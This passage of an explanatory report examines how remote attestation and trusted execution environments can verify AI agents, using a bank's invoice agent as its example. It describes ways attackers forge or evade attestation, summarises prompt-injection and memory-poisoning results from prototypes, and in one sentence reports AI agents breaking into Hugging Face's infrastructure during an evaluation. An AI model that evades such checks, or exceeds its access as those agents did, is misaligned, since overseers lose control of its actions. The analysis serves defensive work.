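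The vendors' position is consistent, but many customers bought TEEs so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. For a bank worried about the wholesaler, the main adversary is a wholesaler with its own server, which the vendors' threat model excludes.

No update will repair existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode, a processor's updatable low-level code, can't change the memory encryption. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also ruled out a software or firmware fix. Intel pointed customers to a memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors and to physical protection of their machines.

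#### Proving who holds the server

If the hardware can't withstand attacks by its owner, the bank needs to know who the owner is. Ordinary attestation evidence doesn't show this because, as Flashbots explains, an attestation report doesn't include the processor's location.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a certificate of ownership:

1. The organisation that runs a server reads the chip's unique identifier from data that the chip maker has signed.
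2. It signs a certificate for that identifier and publishes it.
3. A verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

Keys stolen from other machines fail this test because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. The bank would therefore have to worry only about chips in buildings it has chosen to trust. The check added about five milliseconds to verification on Intel machines. The prototype also covers AMD and Arm, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator.

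Chip makers offer narrower versions of the same idea. Sakurai reports that Intel now ships ownership endorsements with its attestation software, but only for Intel's TEEs, while AMD's equivalent is meant for cloud providers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead ties a TEE to the provider's TPM. According to Sakurai, this takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds per quote and adds the TPM's own weaknesses.

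All these schemes assume that no attacker can reach the organisation's machines. KU Leuven (2025) names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and notes that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The engineer's essay counters that an attacker would have to carry equipment past guards and install it on a live server, which other people would probably notice. The building's cameras might also record the attack. For the invoice agent, a certificate from a large cloud provider is reasonable evidence of custody, but one from the wholesaler would be worthless to the bank.

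### Isolation: side channels and partly protected models

An attacker doesn't need to forge evidence if the agent's own secrets leak, such as the invoice agent's payment key. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This blocks attacks through software, but not an attacker with physical access to the memory. TEE.fail still recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine.

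Compromising one machine does much more damage when machines share a key. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all hold the same master key in SGX enclaves. By compromising one machine, they obtained that key and could decrypt the whole network's confidential data.

Some side-channel attacks need no physical access. Chipmakers can often fix these with microcode updates, so they tend not to last as long as memory-bus attacks. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft recovered model weights by observing encrypted memory. For language models, Forough and colleagues list leakage during text generation as an open problem. A model produces its reply one token at a time, so an observer outside the TEE may learn something from the timing and size of the traffic. Omega's security claims exclude side channels and physical attacks, so they don't cover any of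 these results.

Designs that place only part of a model in a TEE have a further weakness. They save protected memory and let an ordinary GPU do most of the work. Suppose the early layers f run on the unprotected GPU and the last layers g run in the TEE:

answer = g(f(invoice))

Attestation covers only g. The operator can read the weights of f and the invoice it processes. The operator can also replace f with an altered version f′, so the answer becomes g(f′(invoice)) while the measurement of g still matches. The wholesaler could then make the model accept an invoice that the approved model would have rejected. To prevent this, the TEE would have to check the GPU's results, which would reduce the speed gain.

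This conclusion follows from where the boundary lies, not from an experiment on a partly protected agent. Forough and colleagues likewise point out that, for agents in general, protecting inference doesn't automatically protect memory services, tool interfaces or the path between CPU and GPU.

### Inputs that nobody measured

Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them severe. Two arose because the measurement didn't cover data that the host supplied. In one, a configuration file could have made the approved program load malicious code. In the other, a hostile hypervisor could have gained access to protected memory through the tables that describe the computer's hardware to the operating system. The attestation evidence would have stayed valid in both cases.

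Meta now restricts what the configuration file may contain and verifies the hardware tables during start-up. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 problems fully and four partly. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave its reasons. The engineer's essay describes a similar weakness, BadAML, which Edgeless Systems reproduced on AMD hardware. According to the same essay, Google Cloud published no signed reference values for these tables.

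Software engineers can fix such flaws once they find them, which makes them less serious than a flaw in the chip. But no verifier would have found them from the attestation evidence. The bank would want both a hash of what the agent's virtual machine loads and an outside audit of everything it accepts from its host.

### Firmware: patch levels and stolen keys

Because the attestation key changes with the firmware's version, or patch level, a maker can recover from a firmware flaw that leaked keys:

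1. The maker releases corrected firmware.
2. The operator installs it. The processor obtains a new attestation key, and the maker's certificate for this key states the new patch level.
3. The verifier raises its minimum patch level and refuses evidence signed with older keys.

The update does not protect the bank until the third step. An attacker who stole a key from the old firmware can keep signing with it, even if every honest operator has updated. If the verifier allows operators a month to install the update, attackers can also use stolen keys during that month.

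A verifier can't safely rely on the patch level that firmware reports about itself. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client did this, so compromised old firmware could have reported a current patch level. Meta changed the client to use the level in AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

Even a correct attestation check fails if the attacker can derive the attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) that extracts the root seed from which a chip derives these keys. Whoever holds the seed can presumably also compute the key for the newest patch level and pass as an updated machine. The seed is built into the chip, so a firmware update might block the attack but can't make a stolen seed secret again. A cautious verifier would have to stop accepting the affected chip.

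TEE.fail defeats patch-level checks in another way, by taking the key from an up-to-date machine. The remaining defence is revocation. The researchers had built a bot that issued fake evidence with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by adding to its revocation lists and told verifiers to fetch a list issued after 9 November 2025, 12 days after it announced the attack. The test tool supplied with the bot contained an older list and kept accepting the forgeries, as would any verifier using an old copy.

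Revocation works only on keys that someone knows were stolen. Under TEE Anchor, an organisation that suspects a theft can withdraw its own certificate for the machine without waiting for the chip maker. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so forgeries under the old identity no longer match the owner's current endorsement. Neither step prevents an attacker from stealing keys from the same hardware again.

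### Which failures does expiry limit?

When attestation results expire quickly, an attacker has to obtain new evidence every few minutes. Whether this helps the defender depends on what the attacker has to do to get it.

| What the attacker has | What the next renewal requires | Does expiry limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one old report | A report with a new nonce | Yes, if the verifier compares nonces |
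| The private key of one connection | Another stolen key, if every connection uses a new one | Yes, unless the attacker can repeat the theft |
| An attestation key from outdated firmware | Getting past the minimum patch level | Yes, once the verifier has raised the minimum |
| An attestation key from current firmware | Signing another forgery | No, not until revocation |
| A chip's root seed | Computing the current key and signing | No, not until the verifier blocks the chip |
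| Physical custody of the server | Nothing, since the evidence is genuine | No |
| An input that nobody measured | Nothing, since the hash is unchanged | No |

Verifiers don't always meet the condition in the first row. The gap in Project Veraison is one example. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes another, a Keylime verifier that used the same nonce every time, so an attacker could collect valid quotes in advance.

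For a stolen attestation key, the exposure window needs a different formula. The age of the evidence, A, no longer matters, because the attacker can forge a fresh report whenever the verifier asks for one. Let D be the time until somebody discovers the theft, V the time the chip maker then takes to revoke the key, and R the greatest age of the verifier's copy of the revocation list. As before, L is the lifetime of the attestation result, S the longest session and c the clock error. Then

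exposure window ≤ D + V + R + L + S + c

Suppose discovery takes 30 days, revocation takes another 12, and the verifier refreshes its revocation list daily. With the bank's limits of 300, 60 and 5 seconds, the window is 43 days and 365 seconds. Cutting the lifetime of results from 300 seconds to 10 would shorten it by 290 seconds. Refreshing the list hourly would shorten it by 23 hours. If nobody discovers the theft, the window has no upper limit.

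A stolen payment key is easier to contain if the bank also requires a current attestation result from the same connection, because the thief then needs an attestation key as well. If the thief has both keys, the bank has to rely on controls that don't depend on the agent's hardware. For example, a daily limit of 50,000 euros enforced by the bank would cap the loss over those 43 days at about 2.15 million euros.

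## What has been built, and what does it cost?

The attacks on attestation worked on commercial processors, but several systems designed to govern agents through attestation have never used hardware evidence. Two examples from November 2026 are *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* and the prototype in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026), which was built to measure what each layer of defence adds. Both use ordinary software in place of attestation. Such experiments can test whether a verifier decides correctly when given genuine measurements, but not whether a dishonest operator could forge them.

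### Real hardware, emulators and stand-ins

| What produced the evidence | Examples | What the experiments can support |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial TEE | Omega, PAL\*M, *EnclaveX*, Proof-of-Guardrail, Imamura's Attestable Audit | Speed, and whether the parts work together on hardware that operators can buy or rent |
| An emulator | Sokolov's two TPM experiments, the Arm version of TEE Anchor | Whether the protocol and the verifier handle good, altered and replayed evidence correctly |
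| Ordinary software | *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the prototype by Ali and colleagues, the manifest tests by Su and colleagues | Whether a comparison catches a change that the machine reports honestly |
| No full implementation | Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, Segat's shared ledger of verifiers | The argument for the design |

An experiment can run on real hardware without testing every guarantee. Omega's prototype left out the isolation that its policy engine depends on, and Proof-of-Guardrail's enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor.

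### Agent Trust Infrastructure: perfect scores from a simple comparison

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulates eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and five agents that handle student records. A request from another organisation must pass checks on the sender's key, its certificate, the agent's configuration and each tool call. A signed log records the permitted actions.

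The researchers switched the checks on one at a time and tried 14 attacks. They ran each attack with five wordings on five language models, three times each, and a panel of other models judged the outcome. Without any checks, the agents withstood 43 per cent of the attacks, usually because the model refused. With all the checks on, they withstood 84 per cent. Success on harmless tasks barely changed, from 91 per cent without the checks to 92 per cent with them.

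As intended, the attestation check stopped every model swap, edited system prompt and poisoned tool. Before it was added, every model swap had succeeded, while 27 per cent of edited prompts and 81 per cent of poisoned tools were stopped. Across the eleven attacks that the researchers ran at every step, the check raised the average share stopped from about 57 to 69 per cent. It did not help against instructions hidden in data, which the agents withstood about half the time throughout.

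These perfect scores come from a comparison that takes 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to hash the prompt. That is far too short to hash a model's weights, and the program identifies a tool by its module and function names. Omega took 15.6 seconds to attest a model. ATI adds a total of 174 microseconds to each request, mostly to check signatures. That figure doesn't include hardware attestation, which "is not implemented in the current prototype".

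The researchers also released a package that goes further than the simulation. The calling agent's host signs a report of the current model, tools and prompt, and the receiving organisation compares it with the approved versions. A bank using this package would detect an accidental change at the wholesaler but not a deliberately false report, because the wholesaler's own host writes the report. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

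### Controlled autonomy: what each layer adds

Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic requests, 1,093 of them malicious, and sent them all through six versions of a gateway that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run.

| Version of the gateway | Malicious requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Rules based on the user's role | 67.4% |
| The same, plus a ban on reaching another customer's data | 72.3% |
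| The same, plus a policy engine and a risk score | 74.6% |
| The same, plus credential checks, attestation checks or both (three versions) | 75.3% |

In the attestation check, the program that would carry out the action presents a keyed hash of its code measurement and a nonce. The gateway computes the same kind of hash for the expected measurement and compares the two. The prototype has no hardware isolation, and the paper warns that it "must not be read as TEE evidence".

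Attestation seems to add little here (0.7 percentage points, or eight requests), but that figure depends on the mix of attacks. Only 101 malicious requests involved a compromised credential, and the policy engine had already blocked 93 of those for other reasons. The remaining eight looked legitimate in every attribute, but each had both a compromised credential and altered code, so either check alone was enough to catch them.

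When the two faults could occur separately, each check caught compromised requests that the other missed. Across ten sets of requests, 92 compromised requests got past the policy engine. Credential checks caught 61 of them, attestation caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. This result supports asking the invoice agent for both a credential and attestation evidence, although the faults were simulated.

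Even the strongest version let through 58 per cent of the memory-poisoning attacks and 47 per cent of the prompt injections. Adding the policy engine also made the system refuse 4.7 per cent of legitimate requests. Attestation caused no further refusals, but the test included no software updates or lost network connections.

### What a confidential GPU costs

An agent that runs its own language model will probably do most of its computing on the GPU. In benchmarks from 2026, confidential mode reduced throughput by between roughly zero and 39 per cent. All of these benchmarks used Intel TDX to protect the virtual machine.

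| GPU | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
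| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | About 3% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper gives the gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent of the confidential run's throughput. The table's percentages are smaller because they are relative to the ordinary run's throughput. In confidential mode, users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a test under light load would have overestimated its capacity. An operator that loses 15 per cent of its throughput needs about 18 per cent more GPUs to do the same work.

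The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The GPU's arithmetic explains little of the large range. On a newer B300, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 per cent of normal speed, but the model servers they tested lost 13 to 27 per cent of their throughput. They traced the loss to the connection between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, where sustained transfer speed fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Every transfer needs encryption and some preparation, and transfers from one program mostly have to queue.

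Software for serving models normally hides transfer delays by computing at the same time. In confidential mode the transfers block, and the GPU waits. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed by changing one scheduler setting, and up to 92 per cent by moving the waiting to a separate thread, although many of their figures come from single runs. The B200 benchmark gives a simple rule for the other main cost on a single GPU:

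added time per step ≈ commands sent to the GPU × 12 microseconds

In one test, about 185 commands per step added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Bundling the commands removes most of this overhead, and larger batches spread it over more requests. In tests on an H200, *EnclaveX* also found that overhead was high for small batches and short inputs but shrank as batch size and input length grew.

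Agents may incur larger losses than the best figures in the table. The MiniMax results are for requests with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, but an agent often reads a long document and writes a short tool call. With 256 tokens of output, the loss on eight B200s was about 14 per cent. The loss also depends on how engineers divide a model among GPUs, because confidential mode encrypts the traffic between them. With 32,000 tokens of input and short outputs, one model lost 14.5 per cent, while another, divided so that its GPUs exchanged less data, lost 1.9 per cent.

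None of these losses would matter much for the invoice agent. If each invoice needs ten calls to the model at two seconds each, a 20 per cent delay adds four seconds to a payment that is due in days. Starting up can take longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they had adapted. The B200 benchmark excludes start-up and attestation time, so an operator that often restarts agents has to measure both.

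Both Blackwell studies come from companies that build confidential-computing services and so benefit from low figures, though they also published the bad results.

### A million check-ins

If agents spread their check-ins evenly,

appraisals per second = number of agents ÷ seconds between check-ins

For a million agents, AIGA's three lowest intervals give the following loads. The last row is an illustrative mixture.

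| Check-in schedule | Appraisals per second |
|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 12 |
| Every hour | 278 |
| Every 5 minutes | 3,333 |
| 900,000 agents daily, 90,000 hourly and 10,000 every 5 minutes | 69 |

Tiering cuts the load by a factor of almost 50 compared with checking every agent every five minutes. In the mixed fleet, the 10,000 riskiest agents make up 1 per cent of the total but cause nearly half the work.

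Appraisal requires modest computing power. At an assumed 10 milliseconds of processor time each, 3,333 appraisals a second would keep about 33 processor cores busy. Peaks are harder to handle. If all million agents start work within the same minute at 8 a.m., the verifier receives 16,667 requests a second, even if each agent checks in only once a day. Operators can avoid this by adding a random delay to each agent's schedule.

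Requiring fresh evidence before each payment adds to the load. If the 10,000 riskiest agents each make 100 payments in an hour, they need another 278 appraisals a second, four times as many as the mixed fleet's scheduled check-ins require.

#### Caching and passports

Suppose each of the million agents uses five services, and each service requires an appraisal result no more than five minutes old. With background checks, every service asks the verifier separately, so the verifier does 16,667 appraisals a second. With passports, it does 3,333, because each agent shows the same result to all five services. The services check the verifier's signature themselves. Ali and colleagues measured 0.067 milliseconds for checking one common type of signature on an Apple computer, so a single core could check roughly 15,000 results a second.

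The verifier can also cache material that rarely changes, such as the certificate for each AMD chip, instead of requesting it at every check-in. Caching revocation lists or verdicts saves work too, but their age then counts towards the exposure window.

#### When the verifier goes down

Agents that renew their results early can keep working for longer during an outage. If a result lasts L seconds, as before, and agents renew every r seconds, every result has at least L − r seconds left when an outage starts. With five-minute results renewed every 150 seconds, no agent loses access in the first 150 seconds of an outage, and every agent has lost it after 300 seconds. Renewing this often doubles the number of appraisals, to 6,667 a second for a million agents.

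The relying party decides what happens next. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, a specification for connecting agents, requires every check to deny access if it fails. This is the right rule for payments, because if the bank accepted expired results during outages, an attacker with an altered agent would have a reason to knock the verifier offline. For a shop's chatbot, letting results stay valid for longer is safer than making an emergency exception, because everyone knows the limit in advance.

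Recovery creates another peak, since all the agents request new results at once. A verifier that can handle 10,000 appraisals a second needs at least 100 seconds to readmit a million agents. It could serve the payment agents first and have the others retry at random intervals.

### TRACE: a common record for attested agents

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is the most prominent attempt to standardise this kind of evidence. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the specification. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

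TRACE combines existing standards, including the IETF's attestation architecture, its EAT format for claims and its EAR format for verdicts. A sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) happens to describe a payment agent. It contains

- the model's name and a hash of its weights,
- the hardware platform and its measurement,
- a hash of the policy, and whether the software enforces it,
- the sensitivity of the data,
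- a hash of the tool calls and their number,
- the verifier's verdict, and
- a link to an entry in a public log.

Such a record would help an auditor find out which policy applied when the invoice agent made a disputed payment. But some fields can't be independently verified, although the package's description says they all can. The sample includes a weights hash for one of Anthropic's proprietary models, and outsiders can't compute that hash themselves. Someone also has to decide how sensitive the data is, and no measurement can confirm that decision. The sample has no expiry time, so a bank would have to set one before using the record to grant access.

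Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that OPAQUE highlighted a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. TRACE could help prove this, but Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that it wouldn't show that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

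According to the Linux Foundation, developers downloaded the TRACE package nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks. The download count shows interest but not use in production, because automated build systems can download the same package repeatedly. At its launch in June, the package was a "Developer Preview" whose format could still change before version 1.0.

### Microsoft's toolkit: the vocabulary without the hardware

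Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that developers can install now. Microsoft's *ADR 0009* (2025), a record of a design decision, matches the toolkit's parts to the roles in RFC 9334. The attester is the agent, the verifier is a function that checks the agent's reply, and the relying party is the program that called this function.

In Microsoft's toolkit, the evidence is a challenge that the agent signs with a software key. The signature shows that the agent holds the key, but not which program is using it. Endorsements are unsigned registry entries, and Microsoft lists signing them as future work. The reference values are policy rules and minimum trust scores instead of hashes of approved software. Developers can demand a fresh nonce, which also makes the toolkit ignore its cached verdicts.

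The toolkit may be useful inside one company that trusts its own machines. A bank that read "aligned with RFC 9334" in the wholesaler's contract could easily expect hardware evidence and not get any. The ATI researchers examined the toolkit and similar products in October 2026 and found no way for one organisation to check which model and tools another's agent was running.

### What an operator can deploy today

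| Item | Status | Evidence it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines and GPUs | Commercial products | Hardware reports on the platform, with the gaps that Eisoldt and colleagues found |
| Azure's confidential containers | Commercial product | A hardware report with a hash of the container policy |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Released software | Signed messages, no hardware report |
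| ATI's package | Released research software | Signed reports from the agent's own host |
| TRACE | Early specification with a reference implementation | A record tied to hardware evidence |
| AIGA and the EAT profile for agents | Individual drafts | None until somebody implements them |

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) specifies a signed format for recording an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. An attester could include these records in its evidence.

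Phones and other devices outside data centres commonly have the hardware but not the agent software. Forough and colleagues note that Arm TrustZone, which splits a processor into a normal and a secure world, is widespread on these devices. A small program in the secure world could protect an agent's keys, but TrustZone doesn't extend that protection to a separate GPU running the model.

An operator can therefore buy most of the parts but has to assemble them. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that joins them for production agents. A speaker at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) similarly said that nobody yet binds agents' identities to TEEs at scale, and that the Model Context Protocol makes a tool server's identity optional and doesn't tie tool calls to hardware evidence. The invoice agent's bank and wholesaler would need to agree on their own reference values,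 verifier and expiry rules.

### Does any regulator require it?

No regulator is known to require remote attestation specifically for AI agents. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and meet cybersecurity standards, but it doesn't prescribe TEEs or attestation. A company could offer attested records as part of its evidence of compliance, and the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give them. Forough and colleagues list alignment with the Act and with DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, among the field's open problems.

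For now, the requirement is more likely to come from a contract than from a new law. The bank can already refuse payment instructions from any agent that lacks acceptable evidence.
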